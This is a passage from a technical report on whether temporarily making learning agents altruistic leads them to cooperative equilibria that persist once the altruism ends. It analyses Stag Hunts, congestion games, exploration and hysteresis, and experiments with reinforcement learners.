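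Two pessimistic players both start as if they had seen their partner forage nine times and hunt once, and they estimate the probability of hunting from the running count. Their initial belief is 0.1, so if they were selfish they would forage forever. At α = 1 they hunt at once. After nine rounds their count is ten hunts out of 19, so their belief is above 0.5 and α could drop straight to 0 without either player going back to foraging. If α fell gradually, they would need fewer rounds at full altruism, because the critical belief would stay below 0.5 for part of the way down. In this game, the players are certain to escape the bad equilibrium if the altruistic phase lasts long enough, and each player's payoff rises permanently from 1 to 4.

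In the riskier game, a full team reward lowers the critical belief only from 0.75 to 0.375. Two players who start with a belief of 0.5 will hunt under the schedule and forage without it, but two who start at 0.3 will forage either way.

If the two players' initial beliefs are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, full altruism raises the chance that both start out hunting from 6% to 39% and lowers the chance that both start out foraging from 56% to 14%. Otherwise, one hunts and the other forages, and the result depends on whose belief changes faster. The altruistic phase must also last until both beliefs have risen above 0.75, or the players will return to foraging when it ends.

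The two games differ in whether hunting alone helps the partner. In the milder game, hunting alone lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's from 1 to 3, so an altruist is willing to go first. In the riskier game, it lowers the player's payoff by 3 and leaves the partner's at 1, so an altruist has no reason to do it.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a high enough weight, a, on the partner's payoff makes hunting the only outcome that attracts learners. Their proof allows a to be as high as 1, where an agent ignores its own payoff. The riskier game requires a weight of exactly 1, twice what a team reward provides.

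The altruism level that Xu and colleagues calculate is 0 for both games. It measures how much altruism is needed to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and in every Stag Hunt mutual cooperation is already one. For a temporary intervention, the weight at which the bad equilibrium disappears is more useful.

### A game in which the schedule does harm

In the games so far, a schedule has either raised the total payoff or made no lasting difference to it. The next game has three actions, and each player's own payoff for each pair of actions is shown below.

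| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The highest total is 10, when both play A. Suppose each player starts out believing its partner is equally likely to choose any action, picks the best reply to that belief, and then shifts its belief towards what it sees.

Selfish players expect 8/3 from A, 3 from B and 8/3 from C, so both play B. Each then sees the other play B, and the best reply to B is B, so both keep playing it and get 4 each.

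With a team reward (α = 1), the same players see this table instead, in which each number is the average of the two players' payoffs:

| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |

They now expect about 4.2 from A, 2.7 from B and 1.5 from C. Both play A and get 5 each, so at this stage the schedule seems to have worked.

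As α falls, the players' best replies change at two points. If the partner plays A, a player who switches from A to C gains 2 and the partner loses 5, so the player stays with A only above α = 4/7. If the partner plays C, choosing A over C loses the player 1 and gains the partner 6, so the player chooses A only above α = 2/7.

| α | Best reply to A | Best reply to B | Best reply to C | Equilibria without randomising |
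|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/7 to 1 | A | B | A | both A; both B |
| 2/7 to 4/7 | C | B | A | one A, one C; both B |
| 0 to 2/7 | C | B | C | both B; both C |

When the weight is just below 4/7, two players who are each confident that the other will play A both want to play C. If they are exactly alike, they switch together, alternating between A and C. If they differ slightly, one settles on C and gets 7 while the other keeps playing A and gets 0. Below 2/7, the player on A is no longer altruistic enough to accept this and also switches to C. Both now get 1, and neither can do better by switching alone, because A and B both give 0 against C.

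The players could each have had 4 by being selfish throughout, but they never return to B because neither has reason to expect the other to play it. If p_A, p_B and p_C are the probabilities that a selfish player assigns to its partner's actions, it prefers C to B whenever 2p_A + p_C is greater than 4p_B. Equal probabilities favour B, since 2 + 1 is less than 4. If each player treats its initial belief as one observation of each action, a single round of A is enough to make it prefer C. A designer could therefore cause this loss with one altruistic round followed by an immediate return to α = 0.

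A more cautious start does not prevent this, since with equal initial probabilities players choose A first at any α above 2/11. The harm also occurs with other initial beliefs. If both players share an initial belief, selfish learning ends at B for 8/15 of possible beliefs and at C for the rest, for an average payoff of 2.6. Under a team reward, A is at least as good as the other actions whatever the partner does, so learners go to A from almost any starting belief. If the altruistic phase is long enough to change their expectations, they then end at C, with a payoff of 1 each.

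A milder version of the harm can occur in a game with only two actions. Two players each choose between two projects. The better project pays 4 each if both join it, and the other pays 3 each if both join that one. If they choose differently, the player on the better project gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A selfish player joins the better project if it thinks its partner will do so with a probability above 0.2, because that project pays at least 2 whatever the partner does. Under a team reward, this threshold rises to 0.4, because the player also counts its partner's loss when their choices differ. Players who start with a belief of 0.3 would therefore reach 4 each if they were selfish. If they are altruistic for long enough, they settle on 3 each and stay there after the altruism ends.

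Altruism makes coordination harder in this game because, when the players choose different projects, the one who chose the better project does better than its partner. In a Stag Hunt, as Peysakhovich and Lerer define it, the lone hunter always does worse than its partner, so more altruism can only enlarge the basin of the good equilibrium. They warn that in other games altruism may create new equilibria that are bad for the altruist.

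### Permanent altruism in congestion games

Mathematicians and computer scientists have mainly used congestion games, such as the choice of roads described earlier, to study how altruism worsens equilibria. Their results concern players who stay altruistic. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

Chen and colleagues describe altruism by w, the weight a player puts on each of the other players' costs when its own cost has weight 1. With N players, w = α/[N − (N − 1)α]. Both w and α run from 0 for selfish players to 1 for a team reward, but w is smaller than α in between. At α = 2/3, w is 1/2 for two players and 1/6 for ten.

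| Game | Price of anarchy | Selfish (w = 0) | Team reward (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion game with linear costs | (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) | 2.5 | 3 |
| n players sharing the fixed costs of facilities | n/(1 − w) | n | no limit |
| Utility game with diminishing returns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear costs, each player picks one resource from the same list | 4/(3 + w) | 4/3 | 1 |
| Linear costs, very many small users | at most 4/(3 + 2w − w²) | 4/3 | 1 |

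Chen and colleagues take the first and fourth formulas from work published in 2010. They use a three-player game to show that the first is exact. Each player has a short route and a long one. The short routes don't overlap, while each long route shares roads with both of the others. At w = 1, each player has a cost of 3 if all take the short route and 9 if all take the long one. A player who moves alone from the long route to the short one lowers their own cost by 1 but adds 1 to the others' costs, so a fully altruistic player has no reason to move.

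In this example, selfish players would not stay in the bad equilibrium. The first player to switch lowers its own cost from 9 to 8. The second can then lower its cost from 9 to 5, and the third from 10 to 3, which leaves all three with a cost of 3. If a schedule led learners into this equilibrium, they would therefore leave it when α fell.

The same happens in a cost-sharing game. Two players can each use a facility that costs 1 or another that costs 4, and they split the cost if they choose the same one. If both use the expensive facility, each pays 2. A player who switches to the cheap one saves 1, but its partner then pays the whole 4. Players with α above 2/3 therefore stay, and their total cost is four times the lowest possible. Once α falls below 2/3, one player switches to the cheap facility and the other follows.

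Altruism helps in the last two classes of game in the table. In *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, Chen and Kempe (2008) studied traffic with so many users that no single one has a noticeable effect. Besides the bound for linear costs, they proved that the price of anarchy is at most 1/w for a much wider range of cost functions. Where players each pick one resource from the same list, altruism helps only if they choose without randomising. Chen and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is otherwise at least 2 at every level of altruism.

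Unequal altruism can weaken the guarantees further. For linear congestion games with player weights ranging from w_min to w_max, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound of (5 + 2w_max + 2w_min)/(2 − w_max + 2w_min). If some players are fully altruistic while others are already selfish, the bound is 7. It may be higher than any real game reaches, but it gives designers a reason to lower α for all agents together. More generally, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) prove in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that the worst guarantee for a class of games occurs when each player is either entirely selfish or entirely altruistic.

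None of these bounds covers the outcome after the altruism ends, but one that does can be derived for linear congestion games from inequalities that Chen and colleagues use in a proof. Let C be the total cost, and let Φ be the sum obtained by adding, for each road, the cost with one user, with two users, and so on up to the actual number. When a selfish player switches to a cheaper route, Φ falls by exactly the amount the player saves. When players have altruism w, each switch they choose to make lowers (1 − w)Φ + wC in the same way. With linear costs, C lies between Φ and 2Φ.

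Suppose learners find the lowest total cost at w = 1, where the combined quantity is simply C. As w falls, the quantity cannot rise, because Φ is never larger than C, and every switch reduces it further. At w = 0 it equals Φ, so Φ is no higher than the lowest possible total cost. The final total cost is therefore at most twice the optimum, compared with up to 2.5 times for selfish learners who start elsewhere. This requires the agents to find the optimum first and then change routes one at a time, only when they gain by it. They could get stuck before finding it, since the price of anarchy at w = 1 is 3.

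Bounds on the worst equilibrium are also limited for judging a schedule because they may come from a different game at each level of altruism, as Milchtaich (2021) points out in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*. He follows a single game as its players' altruism changes, which is closer to what happens under a schedule. He found that even in symmetric congestion games with linear costs, some inefficient equilibria exist only when altruism is high. But more altruism never lowers welfare if there are very many small users, or if costs are linear and players can split their traffic among several routes.

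*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) traces how a game's equilibrium moves as altruism increases continuously. At a stable equilibrium of a symmetric game, the players' payoffs rise or stay the same, while at an unstable one they can fall. In the paper's example of two competing firms, the same increase in altruism raises profits at the stable equilibrium and lowers them at the unstable one.

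A schedule follows such a path in reverse, so payoffs along a stable equilibrium decrease as α falls. In the two-country climate game, for example, the total payoff from mitigation without offers fell from 1.496 to 1.442. Milchtaich's result applies only while the equilibrium moves smoothly, which it can't do if players choose from a few separate actions. In the three-action game, mutual A stays fixed as α falls, until it stops being an equilibrium at α = 4/7. What players do next depends on their best replies.

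### Testing a new game

The first test of whether a schedule could help in a new game is whether any player at α = 0 would abandon the strategies that give the highest total payoff. If someone would, the schedule cannot preserve that outcome and can at best lead to another selfish equilibrium. Comparing payoffs alone is not enough for this test. In the two-country game, conditional and unconditional promises to mitigate 0.6 pay the same, but selfish countries keep only the conditional ones.

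The next step is to check whether any single player could raise the total payoff by switching away from the bad equilibrium that selfish learners tend to reach. If so, the equilibrium disappears at some α below 1, given by the threshold formula. The learners will then leave it, although they may not reach the best outcome. If no such switch exists, as in the riskier Stag Hunt, the bad equilibrium remains an equilibrium even under a team reward, and learners who start close enough to it will stay there.

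The final step is to start from the outcome with the highest total payoff, let the players make selfish best replies until none of them wants to change, and compare the result with what selfish learners would reach from their usual starting point. This is worth repeating at a few intermediate values of α, since players may leave the best outcome long before α reaches 0. Both simultaneous and one-at-a-time moves are worth trying, because the order can decide which equilibrium the players reach. If the replies lead to a worse outcome than ordinary selfish learning does, as in the three-action game, the designer should leave α at 0 from the start.

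## Temporary changes with lasting effects in learning dynamics

The players in the small games above always chose the action they thought best. Reinforcement learners also explore, sometimes trying actions that look worse. The amount of exploration affects how many equilibria a game has, so a designer can permanently move the learners from one equilibrium to another by raising exploration for a while and then lowering it. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a change persists after its cause is gone.

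An altruism schedule depends on hysteresis, since the agents are supposed to keep cooperating after their altruism ends. Two theoretical papers give precise conditions for hysteresis among learners, but both vary exploration rather than altruism. Their mathematics also applies to altruism in the Stag Hunt and shows why the Prisoner's Dilemma is different.

### Exploration and equilibrium

The first of the two papers, *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018), studies a simple form of Q-learning in which each player estimates the reward from each action and updates the estimate after every reward. The player then picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the estimate for that action and T is the temperature, which sets how randomly the player chooses. (From here on, T stands for temperature, not the temptation payoff.) If the estimates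 for two actions differ by 1, a player picks the better action 98% of the time at T = 0.25 and 73% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0 the player always picks the better action, and at very high temperatures the player picks each about half the time.

When players learn in small steps, their behaviour follows a smooth path called the Q-learning dynamics. Let x be the probability that a player picks the first of two actions, and let D be that action's payoff advantage, given what the partner currently does. Then

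d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = D − T ln[x/(1 − x)].

The first term on the right moves the player towards the better action. The second pulls it back towards a coin toss, more strongly the more one-sided its choices have become. The two terms balance when

x = 1/(1 + exp(−D/T)).

If this holds for both players at once, they are in a quantal response equilibrium, which becomes a Nash equilibrium at T = 0. Yang and colleagues prove that in two-player games with two actions per player, the dynamics settle at a quantal response equilibrium whenever both temperatures are positive.

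A small change in temperature usually moves such an equilibrium only slightly. At certain temperatures, however, two equilibria merge and disappear, or a new pair appears. This abrupt change is called a bifurcation. Players whose equilibrium has disappeared must move to another, which may be far away.

### One player explores more for a while

In Yang and colleagues' main example, two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. If both choose the first action, they get 10 and 2. If both choose the second, they get 5 and 4. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

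Player 1 starts with a temperature of 1 and player 2 with a temperature of 2. They are near the equilibrium in which both choose the second action, and they pick the first with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.14. The designer then raises player 1's temperature to 5 and keeps player 2's at 2. According to the paper's equations, the players' original equilibrium disappears when player 1's temperature reaches about 1.5. At 5, only one equilibrium is left, where player 1 picks the first action with a probability of about 0.57.

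When the designer lowers player 1's temperature back to 1, that probability rises to about 0.997. Both temperatures are the same as at the start, but the players are now at a different equilibrium.

The result also depends on player 2's temperature. Below about 1.44, player 2 would play the second action often enough to draw player 1 back to it. If exploration ends altogether after the change, the total payoff is 12 instead of 9, but player 2 gets 2 instead of 4.

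Yang and colleagues generalise the example in a theorem about two-player, two-action games in which matching choices are equilibria and exactly one of these equilibria gives the highest total payoff of any outcome. A designer can lead the players to that equilibrium by changing their temperatures in the right order, unless each player would lose at least as much by deviating alone from the other equilibrium as from the best one.

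Many Stag Hunts fall under this exception. In the riskier Stag Hunt of the previous section, a player who switches alone loses 1 if both were hunting and 3 if both were foraging. Under heavy exploration, both players hunt and forage about equally often, and foraging is the better reply to a partner who hunts half the time. Both players therefore settle on foraging, the risk-dominant equilibrium, as exploration falls.

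Extra exploration can even destroy existing cooperation. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) simulated a Stag Hunt that pays 3 each for hunting together and 1.5 each for foraging. Their learners started near mutual hunting, explored more for a time, and ended up foraging permanently. The same happens if only one player explores enough. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that players' losses from such exploration can be arbitrarily large, as can their gains in other games.

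The idea of a temporary change with a permanent benefit goes back to Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*. They considered taxes that take a fixed share of everything a player earns. Such a tax shrinks the differences between payoffs, which has the same effect on choices as a higher temperature. In some games, a government could gradually introduce the taxes and then remove them, leaving both players better off than before. Wolpert and colleagues also warn that a small disturbance can push players near a bifurcation to a worse equilibrium, and that undoing it may not bring them back.

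### Leaving a wasteful technology

*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) applies hysteresis to a large population stuck with a wasteful technology. Each technology is worth more to its users the more people use it, but the wasteful one has an extra cost γ between 0 and 1. If a share x of the population uses the wasteful technology, its users get a payoff of x − γ and users of the efficient one get 1 − x.

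Everyone gets 1 if all use the efficient technology and 1 − γ if all use the wasteful one. Someone who switches alone gets nothing, so both situations are stable. Without exploration, the boundary between the two basins of attraction is at x = (1 + γ)/2, above which the population returns to the wasteful technology.

A planner now raises everyone's temperature, for example by taxing income from both technologies at the same rate. At first, a few more people try the efficient technology, but most stay where they are. As the temperature rises, the stable equilibrium with high x moves down and the unstable equilibrium that marks the dividing line moves up. They meet at a critical temperature, and just above it both disappear in a fold bifurcation. In the paper's example, the share using the wasteful technology drops from 69% just before the fold to 15% after it.

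The planner can then return the temperature to zero, either gradually or at once, and the whole population adopts the efficient technology. Payoffs and temperature are back to their original values, and the only lasting difference is that people's choices now lie in the other basin. Leonardos and colleagues describe the bifurcation as giving the population a new memory, although the effect doesn't require anyone to remember anything.

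They prove that this works for every γ between 0 and 1. The critical temperature is always below 1/2, and it is lower when the wasteful technology costs more. The efficient technology is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in this model, so the exception in Yang and colleagues' theorem does not apply.

### A Stag Hunt with altruism and exploration

The following calculation, which is original to this report, combines altruism with exploration. It uses the milder Stag Hunt of the previous section, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1. If the partner hunts with probability p, a selfish player gains 2p − 1 by hunting instead of foraging. A weight of a = α/2 on the partner's payoff adds 3a to this. If both players have the same altruism weight and temperature, they hunt with the same probability in equilibrium:

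p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2p − 1 + 3a)/T)).

At T = 0.25, selfish players have two stable equilibria, in which their probability of hunting, p, is about 0.02 or 0.98. If they start at the low one, p increases slightly as α rises, reaching about 0.15 at α = 0.18. The low equilibrium then disappears in a fold bifurcation, and p climbs to 0.99. When α returns to 0, p falls only to 0.98, so the average payoff has risen permanently from about 1.0 to 3.9.

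| Temperature | α above which the low equilibrium is gone | p before the schedule | p after the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 or more | no separate low equilibrium at α = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exploration therefore makes the bad equilibrium easier to leave, since players who never explore need an α above 2/3 to leave it. But exploration also makes the good equilibrium less distinct, and at T = 0.5 or more, selfish players have only one equilibrium, in which they hunt half the time. A full team reward at T = 0.5 makes them hunt 99% of the time, but p returns to 0.5 as α falls, so the schedule has no lasting effect.

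The equation for p also describes the technology model, if p is the share of people using the efficient technology and γ replaces 3a. Leonardos and colleagues keep γ fixed and raise the temperature until the population passes the fold. An altruism schedule keeps the temperature fixed and passes the same fold by raising 3a. Afterwards, the altruism ends, whereas the extra cost of the wasteful technology remains. In this Stag Hunt, a temporary rise in temperature alone would lead selfish players to choose each action with equal probability, and chance would decide where they went next, whereas altruism tips them towards hunting.

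The threshold also depends on how the learners explore. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses Q-learners that choose at random with fixed probability ε and otherwise take the action with the higher estimate. With ε = 0.1, a forager's partner hunts only 5% of the time, and under the same payoffs foraging stops being stable only when α exceeds 0.6. A designer therefore can't assume that a threshold for one learning algorithm applies to another.

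### No memory in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player's gain from cooperating is 4a − 1 whatever its partner does. The equilibrium probability of cooperation is therefore

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(4a − 1)/T)).

The right-hand side doesn't contain p, so there is exactly one equilibrium for every combination of altruism and temperature. At T = 0.25, players cooperate 98% of the time at α = 1, 50% at α = 1/2 and 2% at α = 0. These figures are the same whether α is rising or falling. A higher temperature makes cooperation change more gradually with α.

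This game is a special case because greed and fear are equal. If fear is greater than greed, cooperation becomes more attractive as the partner becomes more likely to cooperate. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows that a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can then coexist among partly altruistic players who are unsure of each other's altruism.

Lowering the payoff for being exploited from 0 to −1 raises fear to 2 and leaves greed at 1. With very little exploration, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria when α is between 0.4 and 0.8. Players coming down from full altruism would keep cooperating until α fell to 0.4, while players who started out selfish would keep defecting until it rose to 0.8. This hysteresis ends before the schedule does, because selfish players still have only the defecting equilibrium.

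Lasting cooperation is possible if current choices affect later rewards. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which any defection ruins the environment, and players then receive no reward until it recovers. With patient players and little exploration, both cooperation and defection were stable, and about half of all starting points led to cooperation. With moderate exploration, all starting points led to cooperation, but too much exploration made it less frequent. The players were selfish throughout, so the study doesn't test a schedule of temporary altruism, but a game like this has a cooperative equilibrium that such a schedule could lead learners to.

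### Delays that look like memory

Geng and colleagues studied actor-critic learners, which include the A2C agents in the climate experiment. They found that a learner's old preferences fade over a time of roughly 1/T, where T is the strength of exploration. A learner that explores very little can therefore keep a habit long after the reward for it has gone.

The Q-learning equation shows how long cooperation can last in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players have settled at α = 1 and α then drops straight to 0, their probability of cooperating falls to one half after ln 2/T units of time. This is about 3 units at T = 0.25 and 69 units at T = 0.01. One unit is the time a payoff advantage of 1 would take to raise ln[x/(1 − x)] by 1 without exploration.

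Detecting hysteresis therefore requires continuing to train for several multiples of 1/T after α reaches zero. Whether the final selfish phase in the climate experiment was long enough depends on how much the agents were still exploring.

### Pace and the order of the last steps

In the Stag Hunt, the time that agents spend above the threshold matters more than how slowly α falls. In the milder game at T = 0.25, players who start at the low equilibrium need about 3 units of time to reach p = 0.5 when α = 1. At α = 0.2, just above the threshold, they need about 47, because they learn very slowly near where the equilibrium has just disappeared. A schedule that passes quickly through low values of α and never goes higher could end before the players escape.

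As in the version without exploration, α can drop to zero immediately once p is above 0.5, and the players will still end up hunting 98% of the time. Lowering α slowly could help in games where the good equilibrium moves as α changes.

The order of the last steps matters in the riskier Stag Hunt, where a player gains 4p − 3 + 3a by hunting instead of foraging. At temperature T = 0.25, even a full team reward leaves the bad equilibrium in place. If the designer also raises T to 0.6, the bad equilibrium disappears and both players hunt 98% of the time. The designer must then remove both the altruism and the extra exploration.

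| Stage | p if exploration falls first | p if altruism falls first |
|---|---|---|
| Start: α = 0, T = 0.25 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Both raised: α = 1, T = 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One lowered | above 0.99 (α = 1, T = 0.25) | 0.01 (α = 0, T = 0.6) |
| Both lowered: α = 0, T = 0.25 | 0.97 | below 0.01 |

If exploration falls first, the players are almost certain to hunt by the time their altruism declines, and mutual hunting survives. If altruism falls first, hunting collapses when α reaches about 0.42, because each player still explores too much for the other to risk hunting. Reducing exploration afterwards only makes the players forage more consistently. Selfish players can sustain hunting in this game only at temperatures below about 0.28, so a designer should lower the temperature below that level while α is still high and keep it there.

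Real learners also receive noisy rewards, which the smooth equations leave out. A run of unlucky trials can move them out of a stable equilibrium, and exploration makes such runs more common. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies a repeated social dilemma in which learners move between cooperative and defecting equilibria by chance. For cooperation to prevail, learners that explore more must also value future rewards more.

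## Altruistic learners in Stag Hunt games

Experiments show that altruism during learning can change which equilibrium agents reach, which supports part of the reasoning behind the schedule. The main evidence comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer, who trained pairs and small groups of reinforcement learners on Stag Hunt-like games. Altruism usually made joint hunting more common, but it had little effect in some of the larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer also never switched the agents back to self-interest.

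Selfish learners often do badly in these games. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proved a limit for policy-gradient learners, which shift probability towards actions that have earned high rewards. If two such learners start with random probabilities of hunting, the chance that they end up hunting together is at most the chance that at least one of them starts above the critical belief. This limit is below 4% when the reward is 4 for hunting together, 3 for foraging while the partner hunts, 1 for foraging together and −50 for hunting alone.

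Language models trained as agents also have difficulty reaching the cooperative equilibrium. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs that learned a repeated Stag Hunt settled on foraging in nine of ten runs and earned 1.30 per round on average. When one agent learned to steer its partner's learning, both hunted and earned about 3.96.

### What the theorem guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a generalised Stag Hunt with four payoffs. Each player gets h if both hunt and m if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets g and the forager gets c. The game is a generalised Stag Hunt if

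h > c ≥ m > g.

When only one player hunts, that player alone loses from the failed coordination, while its partner does at least as well as if both had foraged. An altruist also values its partner's payoff, so the risk of hunting alone deters it less and it needs less confidence in its partner before it will hunt.

Their Theorem 1 states that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with the weight a that either player puts on the other's payoff. Above a certain weight, joint hunting is the only outcome that attracts learners, even if only one player is that altruistic. That player hunts regardless of what it expects its partner to do, so its partner learns that hunting is the best reply. A corollary extends the result to symmetric two-player games with more strategies, provided that every pure-strategy equilibrium is symmetric and any two strategies form a generalised Stag Hunt.

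The weight that guarantees joint hunting is

a = (m − g)/(c − g).

If foragers get the same payoff whether or not their partner hunts, as in the riskier Stag Hunt earlier, then c equals m. In that case the agent must care only about its partner's payoff, which group averaging never achieves.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also advise against weights near 1, since such an agent may accept a large loss to give its partner a small gain. They therefore ran their experiments with weights of 0 and 1/2. In their matrix game c equals m, so the guarantee does not apply.

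In every generalised Stag Hunt, a full team reward makes hunting the better choice for a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt or forage, however dangerous it is to hunt alone. Under a team reward, hunting alone and foraging next to a lone hunter are worth the same, so they cancel out when the two actions are compared. Only the payoffs for hunting together (h) and foraging together (m) remain, and h is larger than m.

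### Pairs and networks

In the matrix experiment, the payoff was 2 for hunting together and always 1 for foraging, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 300 pairs of policy-gradient learners for 400 rounds each and averaged their behaviour over the last 50. Selfish pairs hunted less as the penalty for hunting alone grew. Altruism made joint hunting more likely without guaranteeing it, and one altruist in a pair was almost as effective as two. Altruistic pairs and pairs with one altruist also did better than selfish pairs in an earlier version of the experiment, which ran for 2,000 rounds and had agents act at random 5% of the time.

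They then placed five agents on a network. Each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbors. On a star network, where four agents connect only to a central one, making the central agent altruistic could greatly improve the outcome. On a fully connected network, even several altruists sometimes made little difference.

The number of partners helps to explain the contrast. If the payoff for hunting alone is −1, a selfish agent on the fully connected network prefers to hunt only when at least three of its four partners do, so one or two altruists that hunt steadily are not enough. On the star, each outer agent's only partner is the centre, so a centre that hunts steadily gives all four a reason to hunt.

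### Groups that share a goal and miss it

The results were worse in the weak-link game, where each player chooses how much costly effort to make and the lowest effort in the group limits what everyone gets. Groups of five coordinated poorly even when all five were altruistic. This is evidence against the assumption behind the schedule that agents with a common objective will find its maximum. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these altruists combined their own reward with the group average and may have kept some self-interest.

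A full team reward could fail too. Suppose high effort lowers a player's payoff by 1, and everyone gets 2 if all five players choose it. High effort is worthwhile for a selfish player only if the other four will all choose it with a probability of at least 1/2. Under a team reward, the player counts only a fifth of its own loss, which lowers the required probability to 1/10. But if untrained agents choose at random, the probability that four of them all choose high effort is only 1/16, so low effort is still the better choice, and learning makes it more common. In a pair, a team reward lowers the required probability to 1/4, and a random partner chooses high effort half the time, so the same learners would succeed.

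The classic case of a missed optimum comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. In their climbing game, which *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still used as a test, both players always receive the same payoff:

| First player | Second player plays A | Second player plays B | Second player plays C |
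|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both players want to reach 11, but A is a bad choice while the partner is still exploring. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculated that if the first player in this table chooses at random, the second gets −6.33 on average from A, −5.67 from B and 1.67 from C. The first player also does best with C against a random partner.

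Claus and Boutilier's learners therefore started by playing C together. The second player then found that switching to B raised the payoff from 5 to 6, and the first player switched to B too, raising it to 7. They stayed there because either player would get −30 by trying A alone. Claus and Boutilier argue that learners whose exploration fades in the right way will almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Agents that could observe their partner's actions did not do much better than those that could not.

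An altruism schedule would change nothing here, because each player's payoff already equals the group average, so the training reward is the same at every α. The theorem also doesn't apply, because a failed attempt to coordinate hurts both players equally, whereas in a generalised Stag Hunt it hurts only the player who hunts the stag.

How often learners miss the optimum depends on their learning rule. Matignon and colleagues found that ordinary independent Q-learners reached the optimal payoff of 11 in only 16% of 500 trials, even with carefully tuned exploration. Three other rules succeeded in every trial. Under one of them, each agent remembers only the best result of each action, on the assumption that its partner caused any worse ones. When payoffs are noisy, this leads the agent to overvalue actions that once got a lucky result. The same rule succeeded in only 7% of trials when one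 of the game's payoffs was random.

### Grid worlds and Pong

In longer games, agents cannot simply choose to hunt. They have to learn a sequence of moves that amounts to hunting, and their partner has to learn a matching one. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in four games, three of them on a grid of five by five squares:

| Game | How cooperation pays | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | both agents get 5 if they step on the stag together; a plant gives 1 to whoever picks it | an agent that meets the stag alone pays a penalty |
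| Harvest | picking a mature plant gives both agents 2; picking a young one gives the picker 1 | the partner picks the plant before it matures |
| Escalation | each step that both agents take onto a lit square gives both 1 | if the partner leaves the path, the agent pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak |
| Escalation Pong | each hit of the ball gives both players 1 | if the partner misses, the player pays a penalty that grows with the number of hits |

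The agents used neural networks and started with no knowledge of the games. They trained for 200,000 episodes in Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 in Escalation Pong, which they learned from pixels. Altruism helped agents reach better outcomes in all four games, and making just one agent altruistic could be enough. Because the pair usually settled on either the safe or the cooperative strategy, the altruist's own payoff was often higher than if it had been selfish.

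Among the grid games, the effect was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt. The game's rules may explain this. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent, so a single altruist can't wait beside it until its partner learns to help. If the altruist approaches, the stag soon reaches it, and the altruist takes the penalty alone. It can escape by moving away, but then it is no longer hunting. A selfish partner that keeps its distance can collect plants undisturbed and rarely experiences the reward for a joint hunt. In the matrix game, by contrast, an altruist that keeps hunting gives its partner a chance in every round to join in.

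Being chased by the stag helps two agents that already stand together, because the stag comes to them. Tang and colleagues saw agents learn this in a very similar game, where some pairs moved to the same square and waited. The best pairs met first and then went after the animal together. Agents trained on a shared reward earned less than these pairs, even though their interests did not conflict.

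In Harvest, changing how long plants stay young changes how many of the possible strategies lead to cooperation, but not the payoff of either equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that the size of a basin depends partly on how easy a strategy is to discover. In such games, a designer can't calculate how much altruism will be enough from the payoffs alone.

### After the altruism ends

Peysakhovich and Lerer kept each agent's altruism constant throughout training. Their experiments therefore test whether altruism helps learners find joint hunting, but not whether joint hunting continues after the altruism ends. In theory it should, because joint hunting is also an equilibrium for selfish players.

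The pairs with one altruist provide some indirect support. The selfish agent in these pairs still learned to hunt with a partner that hunted. If the altruist later became selfish, it would face the same choice and payoffs as the selfish agent. This argument is strongest for the matrix game. In longer games, changing the reward could disrupt a complicated strategy before the agents had adapted to the change.

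Tang and colleagues directly tested a return to self-interest two years before Heitzig and colleagues proposed the altruism schedule. Their method trains agents under several rewards, picks the pair that scores highest under the original payoffs, and continues training it on those payoffs. They applied it to a version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents could catch prey more easily by surrounding it together, but the larger agent could also eat its partner for an immediate bonus.

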